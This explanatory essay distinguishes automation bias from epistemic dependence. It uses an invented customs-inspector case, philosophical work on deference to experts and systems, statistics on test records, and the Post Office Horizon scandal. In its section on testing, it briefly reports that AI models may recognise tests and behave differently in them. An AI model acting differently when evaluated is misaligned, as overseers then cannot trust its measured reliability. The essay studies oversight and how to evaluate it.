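# Automation bias and epistemic dependence: can an operator rationally doubt a system without independent information?

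## Automated advice, automation bias and epistemic dependence

In many workplaces, an automated system recommends a decision and a person makes it. Pilots, radiologists and security analysts all work this way at least some of the time. The person is there partly to catch the system's mistakes, but may fail to do so for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is automation bias, where the person follows the system even though evidence against it is within reach. The other is epistemic dependence, where the person has little or no way of finding out whether the system is right.

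Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation. Philosophers have been more interested in dependence, because it raises the awkward question of what could justify rejecting a system's advice when nearly everything a person knows about the case comes from the system and the system has a better record than people do.

In an invented case, a port X-rays every container that comes off a ship, and software analyses the images. An inspector at a screen decides whether to open or release each container. Several hundred pass in a shift, and unpacking one takes a crew half a day, so she can open only a few. Released containers leave by lorry, and she will probably never learn what was in them. The port bought the software because in trials it found more contraband than inspectors reading the same images by eye.

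### What the inspector gets from the system

The software is a decision aid, an automated system that classifies a case or recommends an action to an operator. The operator, here the inspector, is the person who receives that output and can accept, reject or override it.

Decision aids differ in how much of the thinking they leave to the operator. An alert, such as a red frame around part of an image, only draws attention, and the inspector has to work out what the shape might be. A score, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, indicates how suspicious a container is, but it means little until she knows how often containers with that score hold contraband. A recommendation, such as "open" or "release", leaves her the least to work out because the software has already interpreted the image. The form of the output seems to affect how people behave. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski,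 Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), drawing on a 2010 paper by Parasuraman and Manzey, notes that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends specific actions and when users get no indication of how confident it is in each case.

The absence of an alert is also information. If the software flags most of the contraband that passes through, a container without a flag is probably clean. Inspectors are least likely to examine this kind of output because nothing appears on the screen.

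The inspector overrides the system when she decides against its output, either by opening a container it has cleared or by releasing one it has flagged. If she opens a cleared container, she will know by the evening whether she was right, but if she wrongly releases a flagged one, most likely nobody will find out. Opening a container shows whether the system was right, but it is expensive and she needs a reason to do it, so it cannot also serve as the check she makes beforehand.

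### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is following a system's output, or its lack of an alert, despite contrary evidence that the operator has or could reasonably obtain. It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when an inspector releases a container because the screen shows "release", although cigarettes are hidden behind the declared cargo. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the inspector lets through a container with a visibly broken door seal because the system did not flag it. In an example from Jovchevski and colleagues, a pilot on autopilot misses a drift in altitude because no warning sounds, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan.

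Neither error proves bias by itself, because any operator who follows an imperfect system will sometimes act on a wrong output. The error is due to bias if she ignored evidence or did not bother to look at it.

Writers often confuse complacency with automation bias. Complacency means that the operator monitors less often, or less carefully, because things have gone well for a long time. An inspector who has stopped checking door seals is complacent even on a day when every container is clean and every decision is correct. Automation bias, by contrast, shows up in a decision. The two overlap most in omission errors, where the system gave no alert and the operator had stopped looking. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both to trusting the automation more than it deserves.

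### From control rooms to cockpits

The worry predates the term "automation bias". In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can enlarge the problems with human operators that designers hoped to eliminate. Designers regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

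Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore install alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is not working. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

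Bainbridge's more serious irony applies even to a fully attentive operator. The plant installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, but the operator must now check that it is doing the job well, which she called "an impossible task". If a computer considers more dimensions than a person can, and does so faster and by more exact criteria, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge, at some higher level, whether its decisions look "acceptable". But if the firm brought in the computer because human judgement was not adequate for these decisions, it is unclear whose decision should win when the two disagree.

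The problem of attention led to the research on automation bias. The impossible task is close to what philosophers would soon call epistemic dependence, and psychologists mostly did not study it in the following decade.

Those psychologists were chiefly Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, who studied the question among pilots. In a 1998 study, which Jovchevski and colleagues treat as the classic source, Mosier and her co-authors described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The pilot uses the computer's cue as a mental shortcut instead of cross-checking the available instruments.

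*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, describes an experiment in which students flew simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while monitoring a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that every other instrument was always accurate. The right answer was therefore always on the screen, but many students still followed the aid. The experiment depends on those gauges, because without them there would have been nothing odd about doing what the aid recommended.

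### Epistemic dependence

An operator is epistemically dependent on a system when it is difficult for her to verify its outputs independently. The philosopher John Hardwig described this kind of dependence on human experts in 1985. He had good reason to believe what physicists hold about relativity, but could not assess it himself. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, applies the idea to computer systems and presents Jeroen van den Hoven's argument that such an operator cannot rationally refuse to defer, that is, to give the system's judgement more authority than her own. Rooksby points out that epistemic dependence is very common, since most people cannot establish for themselves that the building they work in will stay up. Dependence also varies in degree. An inspector with a weighbridge reading, the shipper's papers and a telephone is somewhat dependent on the scanning software,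 while one who sees only the word "release" depends on it almost completely. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, call dependence harmful when clinicians cannot assess an output on the spot and so are morally obliged to comply, because they could not justify the risk of refusing at that moment.

### Two inspectors and the same mistake

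Suppose two inspectors see the same software output, which classifies a container's contents as floor tiles, rates it low risk, and recommends release. The container actually holds cigarettes, but both inspectors release it.

The first inspector had the shipper's cargo manifest on her desk. It listed the contents as cotton shirts, but the software, which does not use the manifest, identified them as tiles. Shirts and tiles look nothing alike in an X-ray, so either the software had misread the image or the shipper had lied, and both were reasons to look inside. She could have found the discrepancy in half a minute, but she either did not read the manifest or read it and accepted the software's result anyway.

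The second inspector works on a different quay, where manifests go straight to an office across town, so she has only the system's recommendation. She knows the system does better than inspectors on average.

Both inspectors have made a commission error, and the cigarettes are gone in both cases, but only the first inspector has shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues draw the same distinction with two pilots. One follows an automated navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the flight instruments, which may well be automation bias. The other follows the same instruction with no contradictory evidence available, which is not automation bias because there is nothing for the pilot to neglect. They treat the presence of contrary evidence as part of the concept, whether the bias is explained by mental economy or by excessive trust.

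Even with the manifest, the first inspector's case is not simple. Rooksby imagines an air traffic controller who has seen a plane heading for a runway that the information system reports as clear. The controller may still act on the system's information because the system is generally far more reliable than she is. Whether that is bias or good sense depends on how good each source is. But the controller and the first inspector each have two sources to weigh against each other, while the second inspector has only one.

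Time matters as much as place in deciding whether information is "within reach". A manifest in the next room probably counts, but one that takes a day to request does not if the lorry leaves in ten minutes. Jovchevski and colleagues accordingly exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. They apply this to Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces used during the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets. Evidence suggests that analysts frequently approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after a few seconds, and some commentators have called this automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue instead that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify a target or to act on what they found, the resulting deaths are examples of wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. This seems right, and it means that an organisation can, just by speeding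 up the line, push its staff from the first inspector's position into the second's without removing any documents.

A port that audited its decisions could easily miss the difference, because its log would show that both inspectors accepted a wrong recommendation. We would expect a high rate of wrong acceptances from careless staff, but also from careful staff who had no other information. Auditors cannot tell the two apart from the log unless it records what else each inspector could have consulted.

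### Why the difference matters for oversight

Human oversight means assigning people to monitor a system, judge its outputs and intervene where needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts from earlier work four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, she must be able to change the outcome, understand enough to judge it, and be able and willing to do the job attentively. The first inspector fell short on attention or willingness, at least for that half minute. The second has a working "open" button and may be fully attentive and willing, but she lacks epistemic access.

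Training against automation bias teaches people the habits of checking other instruments and remembering that the system sometimes fails. This may well help the first inspector, who has a manifest to check. The second has no other instrument, and a general lesson in scepticism could make her less accurate. Suppose the software is right 95 times in 100 and, after the course, she rejects one recommendation in ten at random. About 95% of the recommendations she rejects will have been correct, so her accuracy falls from 95% to 86%. To improve on the software, she would need to know which recommendations to reject, and she can't learn that by being more vigilant.

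Current concern centres on automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, concludes that this bias "persists with new AI tools", including those used in medical diagnosis. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. Someone who can correct an error with some effort is in the same position as the first inspector.

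Most of the remedies in the same report suit her too. Organisations could make people more accountable for their decisions, run "reliance drills" to see whether staff over-rely on AI, or teach AI literacy. Another proposal, to help users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, could help the second inspector. If she knew that the software does badly with refrigerated containers, she would have a reason to hesitate over one. Bengio and colleagues add that how useful such measures are varies a good deal with the task and the setting, and that researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice.

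An oversight rule that treats every failure to object as a failure of attention will require little more than a signature from the second inspector. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, discusses Bainbridge's monitoring problem and automation bias alongside Green's 2022 argument that policies for human oversight of government algorithms function as rubber stamps in practice. Both lazy officials and diligent officials who cannot check anything would produce that result.

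The first inspector can also end up in the second's position. Bainbridge warned that skills fade without practice, and that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises the same possibility for pathologists. As AI takes over the routine analysis of smears, they may lose the perceptual fluency they need to recognise when it is wrong. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. They describe research in this area as nascent, and one study of clinicians is not much to generalise from. If the effect is general, though, an inspector who does not check manifests may eventually be unable to tell when one is suspicious, and the manifest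 on her desk would then no longer be evidence she could use.

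## The argument that a dependent operator cannot rationally doubt

The inspector without a manifest released the cigarettes because the software recommended it and she had nothing to check the recommendation against. According to one argument, she could not rationally have doubted it at all, though many people would say she should have been more doubtful. The argument was originally about human experts, and philosophers of technology later applied it to computers.

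### Believing an expert without the expert's reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. So either many ordinary beliefs are irrational, or people can have a good reason to believe something without having the evidence themselves.

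Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe a proposition without having the evidence for it. It is enough that an expert has good reasons to believe the proposition and that the layperson has good reasons to believe the expert has them. This holds even if the layperson has not done the research, could never do it, and would not understand the results. Otherwise, he points out, people would become less rational as their culture came to know more, since nobody can hold more than a fraction of the relevant evidence.

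B's reasons are odd because they are about A. The medical case for a diagnosis gets no stronger when the patient learns that her cardiologist has evidence for it. Hardwig therefore declines to call B's reasons evidence for the proposition. Someone might object that a good doctor's opinion is obviously evidence, and Hardwig concedes that this dispute is about what the word means. He needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's, so someone in the chain must have investigated the matter itself.

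Hardwig then considers the obvious advice to B, to read up on the subject and think for herself. This might free her from depending on a particular expert, but if she tried it with all of them, her beliefs would become cruder and less reliable. He concludes that a layperson "cannot rationally refuse to defer" to the experts she acknowledges. She may raise objections, and the expert may even concede one, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether an objection is good. Sometimes she will have to accept that her objection is bad even though it still looks good to her.

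B may still refuse to defer if she has reason to think that the expert is biased, lying, or covering for colleagues. When the experts disagree, she should suspend belief if she can. And she cannot defer if she has no way of finding out who the experts are.

None of this obviously applies to software. Hardwig defines experts by the sustained inquiry they have carried out, and a scanning program has not inquired into anything. *Experts or Authorities?*, a paper on the supposed superiority of AI systems, similarly holds that expertise requires understanding and that these systems lack it. It also rejects the view that people have an epistemic obligation to rely on a system because it is highly accurate. In *Epistemically engineered environments*, Goldberg (2017) takes the middle position that relying on an instrument differs from relying on what a person tells us but can still be a kind of epistemic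 dependence.

For the inspector, whether the software counts as an "expert" probably matters less than the port's trials, in which it found more contraband than people did. Nobody would trust her own hand over a thermometer just because the thermometer doesn't understand heat. But unlike Hardwig's layperson, who can put an objection to the expert and get an answer, the inspector has nobody who could tell her that her worry is a good one.

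### Van den Hoven's computer users

Van den Hoven extended the argument to computers in a 1998 chapter for a handbook on public administration. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp 2022) quotes his definition, under which a user is dependent on a system if she can explain what she did, and why, only in terms of the system. She may have no "system independent reasons" to offer. If a supervisor asks the inspector why she released the container, she can answer that the software recommended it. If he asks why she followed the recommendation, she can add that the software is usually right, but she can say nothing about the container itself.

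Hardwig was fairly unconcerned about this and called the ideal of always thinking for oneself romantic and unrealistic. In the abstract of *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven treats the loss of this ideal, which both men trace to Kant, as a moral problem. He says computers let people reason and decide beyond their unaided abilities, which he calls "epistemic empowerment", but users may come to a point "where their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp".

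He thought the danger greatest in an "epistemic niche", a workplace in which the operator can hardly get around the information system. In Rooksby's summary, he sets four conditions for such a niche. The first is inscrutability, which means that nobody can see or keep track of everything the computers are doing. The second is pressure, which means that the operator has to decide, has very little time, and cannot get extra expertise from outside. The third is error, which means that the system may be wrong in ways that testing cannot rule out, because of bugs, a faulty model of the world, brittleness, or unexpected behaviour when several systems are connected. The fourth is opacity, which he derives from the other three. It means that the operator cannot question the system in the ways that people traditionally use to find out who is an expert and whether to rely on them.

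Van den Hoven describes users as "epistemically enslaved" to a system when they depend on it and are "narrowly embedded" in a niche of this kind.

Niches can form gradually. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a doctoral thesis on digital authority, shows this with the history of parking enforcement. Parking officers at first relied on their eyes and memories. Later they could also check meters, and then printed tickets behind the windscreen. When drivers began to register their number plates electronically, the printed tickets disappeared and officers had to rely on their handheld computers. Some cities now use camera cars that read more than 1,000 plates an hour, and an officer visits a street only after the system has reported a violation there. She can still check whether, for instance, the driver was just buying a ticket, but only for cars the system has flagged.

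Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022) restate Van den Hoven's position in *Designing for Responsibility*. They argue that the operator lacks independent resources with which to contest an output, and so cannot morally justify deviating from the system at the moment of decision. They add that this applies even more to AI than to complex rule-based systems. The qualification "at the moment of decision" is important because they also think that users have a duty to look into a system before they start relying on it.

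### The argument in four steps

Put together, Hardwig's point about experts and van den Hoven's point about users give roughly this argument:

1. The operator cannot assess the system's output herself.
2. She has good reason to think that the system is more reliable than she is in cases of this kind.
3. Nothing she knows about this case counts against the output.
4. Therefore, she cannot rationally refuse it.

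Neither philosopher states the argument in quite this way, and Hardwig would not need the third premise. He thinks laypeople should defer even when they have an objection that seems good to them, because they are poor judges of objections. This is plausible for cardiology but less so for a cargo manifest, since an inspector needs no special training to notice that cotton shirts are not floor tiles. Without the third premise, the argument would imply that the inspector who had a manifest on her desk should disregard it. The premise limits the argument to the inspector who had only the recommendation, which makes it much harder to attack.

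The argument has force because if the inspector rejects "release", she has to replace it with her own judgement about the container. She has no information on which to base one, and she knows that people in her position do worse than the software even when they have the images in front of them. If she refuses anyway and her supervisor asks why she stopped this container and not the one before it, she will have no reason to give, because she knew exactly the same about both.

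The second and third premises are both open to dispute. A good record may show less about the next container than it seems to, and an operator may have grounds for suspicion without another source of information. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes deference conditional. Users may withhold it if, for example, the system has not demonstrated its reliability or is not open about its limitations. Deferring becomes irrational if the system overlooks contrary considerations that a competent person would recognise. These are grounds for denying that a given operator is in the position the argument describes, but they leave open what follows for an operator who is.

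### What "doubt" can mean

"She cannot rationally refuse it" seems to rule out doubt, but "doubt" can mean different things. The inspector might believe that the output is false, or merely be less than certain that it is true. Whatever she believes, she might also delay acting on it or look for a way to check it. Suppose that 95 out of 100 of the software's "release" recommendations are right, and that she knows nothing that distinguishes this container from the others.

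It would be irrational for the operator to disbelieve the recommendation. On her information, it has a 5% chance of being wrong, so it is 19 times more likely to be right. Treating the matter as fifty-fifty would be a smaller mistake, but still a mistake, because it ignores the system's record. Hardwig allows for this second mistake when he writes that the layperson lacks good enough reasons even for not believing what the expert believes.

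The same record that rules out disbelief also requires some uncertainty. If she is 95% confident, she allows a 5% chance of error, and if she were completely confident, she would be overrating the software. If she releases 300 containers in a shift, she should expect about 15 mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 releases are right is about one in five million. So she can believe of each container that it is fine and still be practically certain that some are not. Hardwig would agree, since he says that even the best experts are not guaranteed to be right.

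Whether she should hold off or seek a check depends on costs as well as probabilities. Suppose that opening a container costs €1,000 and always reveals what is inside. If missed contraband costs €10,000, releasing the container carries an expected loss of 5% of that, or €500, and opening it is not worth the money. If missed contraband costs €50,000, the expected loss is €2,500 and she should open it. In general, the check pays for itself when

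probability of error × cost of the error > cost of the check.

With a 5% chance of error, checking a container is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than 20 times as much as the check. The operator's opinion of the software is the same whether or not an error would cost that much. If it would, she opens a container that she believes is harmless, much as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down.

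This calculation has two complications. First, if every container carries the same 5% risk, it favours opening either all of them or none, and her crew can open only a few. She could pick those few at random, which requires no suspicion about the containers she picks, and over time the port would learn from the results whether the software is still right 95% of the time. Second, someone may already have taken the costs into account. If the port set the software to recommend release only when the expected loss was acceptable, she counts the same costs twice by adding her own safety margin. If the output is only a classification, such as "floor tiles", nobody has weighed the costs yet and she has to do it.

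The argument rules out believing that the output is false, but it does not rule out being uncertain of it. Nor does it settle what to do, since Hardwig was writing about belief. It would be rational for van den Hoven's operator to want a check on the output. If she cannot seek one, this is because the niche gives her no time and no access to outside help.

Even an operator who cannot check a system's output may have a cautious option. For example, a doctor on a night shift might use a system that rates a patient as 95% likely to be well enough to go home. The doctor has no reason to disagree, but if a wrong discharge could kill the patient and a night under observation is a minor burden, the doctor can easily justify keeping her in. So Sattlegger and colleagues' claim that an operator cannot justify deviating at the moment of decision looks too strong as a general rule. It is more convincing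 when rejecting the system's advice is the riskier choice, such as when the system advises keeping the patient in and the doctor wants to send her home.

### Rooksby's objections

Besides her objections about blame, Rooksby raises two objections to the idea of epistemic enslavement that bear on belief. The first is that the condition is too ordinary to deserve the name. Most people lack the knowledge to cross-examine a mechanic, and mechanics make mistakes that their customers cannot spot, so this everyday case already meets the conditions of inscrutability and error. She thinks opacity is not really separate from the other conditions. That leaves only pressure, so enslavement amounts to depending on something under time pressure. By that standard, she might be enslaved to her mechanic, the makers of her power tools and even her own glasses.

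Hardwig's paper supports her, because he found the same dependence among experts. One of his examples is a physics article with 99 authors, reporting an experiment that took about 50 person-years of work on the equipment and perhaps another 50 to collect the data. He says many coauthors will not know how the team arrived at a given number in such an article. If dependence destroyed people's ability to think for themselves, physicists would lose that ability too.

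Van den Hoven could reply that a common condition can still be serious, and that the deadline, which Rooksby treats as a small addition, accounts for most of the difference. A driver who distrusts one mechanic can take the car to another, and Hardwig's layperson can check on an expert by asking other experts. Someone in a niche can do neither. The driver also gets feedback, because she will find out that the fuel gauge is wrong when the car runs out of fuel. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that recruiters who use automated scoring often get no such feedback, because they never meet the good candidates whom the system wrongly rejected. The inspector is in the same position with the containers she releases. This reply seems good, but it makes the problem one of working conditions, which an employer can change.

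Rooksby considers her second objection more important. As she reads him, van den Hoven claims that an operator in a niche literally has no choice but to believe the system. He starts from the widely held view that people cannot simply choose their beliefs. He adds that operators are trained to take the system's picture as accurate, and infers that its outputs compel belief. Rooksby accepts that beliefs are not a matter of choice, but denies that operators are therefore compelled to believe the system. Drivers usually believe the fuel gauge, with good reason, without being compelled to.

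Real compulsion would look more like the case of Mr Truetemp, which Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss and which comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A device implanted in Truetemp's brain without his knowledge gives him correct beliefs about the temperature, bypassing his thinking altogether. An operator who reads a screen at least knows where the information comes from and can question it.

Rooksby also borrows the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. Believing something means feeling that it is true, while accepting it means deciding to use it as a premise in one's reasoning, whether or not it feels true. Her air traffic controller, who saw a plane heading for the runway, may believe that the runway is not clear and yet accept that it is. A market analyst who doubts a computer's recommendation might still carry it out because he thinks the computer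 has more expertise. If things go wrong, Rooksby says, such people can argue that it was rational to defer, but not that they had no choice.

Rooksby is surely right about compulsion. But van den Hoven could give up that claim without much loss, since none of the four steps above depends on it. They concern what the operator has reason to believe, not what she is psychologically able to believe. He could add that in both of Rooksby's examples the person has some reason to disagree with the system, so the third premise is false in those cases. An operator who thinks poorly of a system but has orders to use it can also accept its output without believing it, and then the second premise is false. An inspector who respects the software and has no other information has little occasion to do this.

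The distinction between accepting the output and believing it could matter a few seconds later, though he might question its use because the controller clears the runway either way. Rooksby herself says that people in this position may have no reasonable alternative to accepting the system's output. But a controller who accepts it without believing it will probably keep an eye on that plane and report the discrepancy at the end of her shift, which she would have no reason to do if she believed it.

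### Why transparency does not end dependence

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that opacity and dependence are separate problems, so showing operators how a system works would not necessarily end their dependence on it. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, they call a process opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that matters for judging its results. They define dependence by how difficult it is to verify an output independently, and section one adopted this definition.

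They separate the two with the example of an algorithm that flips a coin to decide between A and not-A. The algorithm is completely transparent, but a user who must choose between A and not-A with only its output to go on still depends on it. If the port's software worked this way and the inspector knew it, she would fully understand how it had arrived at "release" but still have no idea what was in the container.

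The coin also shows that dependence alone is not a reason to defer. An inspector who knows about the coin has no reason to think the software more reliable than herself, so the argument fails at its second premise. Hardwig's account of dependence includes having good reason to trust the expert. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp leave this condition out because an employer can make people use a system they have no reason to trust. Transparency helped the inspector by showing her that the output was worthless, but it did not give her anything to use instead.

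The reverse combination is also possible. An inspector may have no idea how a neural network turns an X-ray into a risk score, but if she can easily open the container, she hardly depends on the score. This is a reason to question the claim that van den Hoven's argument applies to AI "all the more". AI systems are harder to scrutinise than rule-based ones, but an official who sees nothing about the case except a score cannot check it against the facts, whether it comes from a neural network or a simple formula.

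Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that explanations of a system's output sometimes help users notice that an algorithm has gone wrong, and they count explanations as a limited form of independent verification. An explanation can show that an output rests on poor grounds, but it cannot add a new fact about the case. Their main example is the USS Vincennes, a warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. A more transparent identification system would still have left the crew relying on information from that system. The commercial flight log, which listed the airliner's departure, was a separate source of information.

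Transparency could be enough in one sort of case, where the answer follows from known information and rules. Weggemans recounts that software in Washington State's prisons miscalculated some inmates' sentences for thirteen years, and more than 3,200 people left prison too early. The error came to light when an assault victim's family noticed that the attacker was due out before the court-ordered date. Until the software was fixed, the governor had staff work out release dates by hand. They could do this because a release date follows from the court's sentence and the rules for calculating it, so anyone with both, and enough time, can check the answer. But the contents of a container do not follow from an X-ray image and a set of rules, so the inspector could go through every step of the software's calculation without finding the cigarettes.

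## What testing and past success show about the next decision

The argument against doubting a system depends on the operator having good reason to think it more reliable than she is. At the port, the inspector's reason is the software's track record. Engineers tested it on containers whose contents they knew, a regulator approved it, and it has since handled a few hundred thousand containers without a scandal. Nobody has measured how accurately the inspector reads X-rays, so when she disagrees with the software, she is weighing a hunch against a measured accuracy rate.

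The evidence favors the software less than it seems to. The inspector has no accuracy score but may still be accurate. The port's trials compared the software with inspectors on average, so they provide little evidence about this inspector. The evidence for the software also overlaps. If the regulator relied on the manufacturer's tests, its approval adds little to them, and the years of use without known problems may add less than they seem to.

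### From the record to one container

An operator might reason that because the software has been right about 97% of containers like this one, there is about a 97% chance that it is right this time. People reason the same way about surgeons and used cars, and usually they should. But the inference is sound only if someone found out whether the software was right about the earlier containers, and if those containers resemble the one on the screen.

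Testers have the advantage of knowing the answers. Suppose they pack 300 containers themselves and the software classifies every one correctly. It may still make mistakes. With an error rate of 1%, it would get through 300 independent tests without a failure with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but they can't say that it is zero. Statisticians call the general shortcut the rule of three:

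upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure

The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure among the 300 tests would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

"95% confidence" means that if the true error rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on how good the software seemed beforehand, so it may not be 95%. Even a 1% error rate may not be small, since an inspector who releases 300 containers in a shift would make about three mistakes on average.

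The rule also assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the containers the port will receive. Three hundred images of the same twenty containers are closer to twenty tests than to 300. If the testers packed only dry goods, their result provides no evidence about refrigerated containers, however many tests they ran.

### Right 97% of the time, but about which containers?

Suppose that 5% of the port's containers are refrigerated, and that the cooling machinery confuses the software.

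| Containers | Number in 1,000 | Software right | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 950 | 99% | 9.5 |
| Refrigerated | 50 | 59% | 20.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 97% | 30 |

The 97% figure is correct for all containers combined, but it is not the software's accuracy on either type, and two thirds of the errors come from 5% of the traffic.

If the inspector can see that a container is refrigerated, she should use the 59%. If she can't tell, 97% is the best figure she has, and she would be wrong to lower it just because some containers are harder than others.

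Now suppose that inspectors reading the images by eye are right 90% of the time on both dry and refrigerated containers. In the port's trial, the software would beat them overall, 97% to 90%, even though it is right only 59% of the time on refrigerated containers. An inspector who followed the software on dry containers and her own reading on refrigerated ones would be right about 98.6% of the time, better than either alone. So recognising an unusual case can justify doubting the software even without a second source of information.

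Once she starts narrowing the class, though, it is hard to know where to stop. The container is refrigerated, but it also holds fish and came through the scanner in heavy rain, and nobody has tested the software on wet containers of fish. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A representative test of 300 containers would include only about 15 refrigerated ones. If the software got nine of them right, its true accuracy on refrigerated containers could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 84%. The test gives a much more precise estimate of accuracy for containers in general than for containers like hers. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp similarly write that an overall sense of a system's reliability offers little help in deciding whether it is correct in an individual case.

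### How a good record can mislead

The software's accuracy can fall when the traffic changes, even if the software doesn't. If refrigerated containers rise from 5% to 20% of the traffic, accuracy falls from 97% to 91%. Smugglers might cause such a shift deliberately once they learn what gets through. After an update, the program in use is no longer the one that passed the tests, even if the containers stay the same.

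A high score can also come from the base rate, which is the share of cases that contain what is being looked for. If one container in 200 holds contraband, a program that clears every container is right 99.5% of the time but finds no contraband.

Tests of current AI models have their own problems. A language model's training text may include published test questions and their answers, so a high score may partly measure memory. The marking can also be wrong. Programming tests usually run the model's code against automatic checks, and a badly written check can reject a correct program or pass a broken one. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues, in the safety report discussed earlier, write that it is increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently in tests, the rule of three fails however many tests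 the developer runs, because none of them is a sample of how the model behaves in real use.

Past use avoids that problem because the cases are real, but often nobody learns whether the system was right. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe recruiters who never meet the candidates their scoring system rejects. The recruiters may hear little even about the candidates they forward.

Suppose an employer uses such a score to choose 100 people from 1,000 applicants, and 80 of them turn out well. The employer can't tell from its personnel files whether the score helped, because they cover only the people it hired. If 80% of all the applicants would have turned out well, choosing at random would have done just as well on average, and the employer has turned away 720 good people.

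The port could fill this gap by opening a random sample of the containers that its software clears. If it opened 300 and found nothing, it could infer from the rule of three that fewer than about 1% of cleared containers hold contraband. At the €1,000 per container assumed earlier, this would cost €300,000. And if only one container in 200 held contraband to begin with, the result would not even show that the software was better than clearing everything. The expense of getting good evidence about rare failures is probably one reason why organisations rely on free evidence instead.

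The easiest evidence of reliability to collect is how often operators accept a system's recommendations, but an acceptance is evidence that the system was right only to the extent that the operator would have objected if it had been wrong. Suppose inspectors accepted 9,900 of the last 10,000 recommendations. A manager might report that experienced staff agreed with the software 99% of the time. If an inspector accepts 99% of correct recommendations and 95% of incorrect ones, her acceptance multiplies the odds that the software is right by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, which raises a probability of 97% to about 97.1%. If she has no information except the recommendation, her acceptance doesn't change the probability, and counting it as confirmation means counting the software's recommendation twice. If the 99% figure then persuades another inspector to defer to the software, her acceptances add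 to the same error in next year's figure.

### The Post Office and Horizon

For years, the British Post Office relied on a record with several of these faults to defend Horizon, a till and accounting system it introduced in 2000. ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed, designed and operated the system. Horizon sometimes wrongly showed money missing from a branch, and the Post Office held the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, responsible. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that this led to the wrongful prosecution of around 1,000 people. Some went to prison and some took their own lives.

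*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court ruling on the Horizon software, describes what a sub-postmaster could do about a shortfall. Every four or five weeks she counted her cash and stock and typed in the totals, and Horizon compared them with what it calculated she should have. If she was less than £150 short, she had to put in her own money. From 2005, she could either pay larger sums at once or "settle centrally", which meant asking for time to pay. Her branch could not trade in the next period unless she completed the statement on Horizon's figures. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a Fujitsu witness confirmed that this was deliberate. She could telephone a helpline, but Horizon kept no record that she disagreed.

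Unlike the inspector who sees only the word "release", she had some information of her own. She could count the cash again, and she knew whether she had taken any. But a shortfall is the difference between two figures, and recounting could check only one of them. To check Horizon's figure, she needed the branch's transaction logs, which were available for 42 days, later 60, and which she could print on till roll. At an earlier trial, a Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long the roll would be for one day at a busy branch.

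Even a sub-postmaster who read the whole roll might have found nothing. The experts for both sides agreed that some causes of shortfalls were difficult or impossible to identify from the data available to her. Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into her accounts without her knowledge, and these could look as though she had made them. Before 2009, Fujitsu kept no log of staff using their most powerful access rights. From then until July 2015, its logs showed only when staff had signed in and out, not what they had done.

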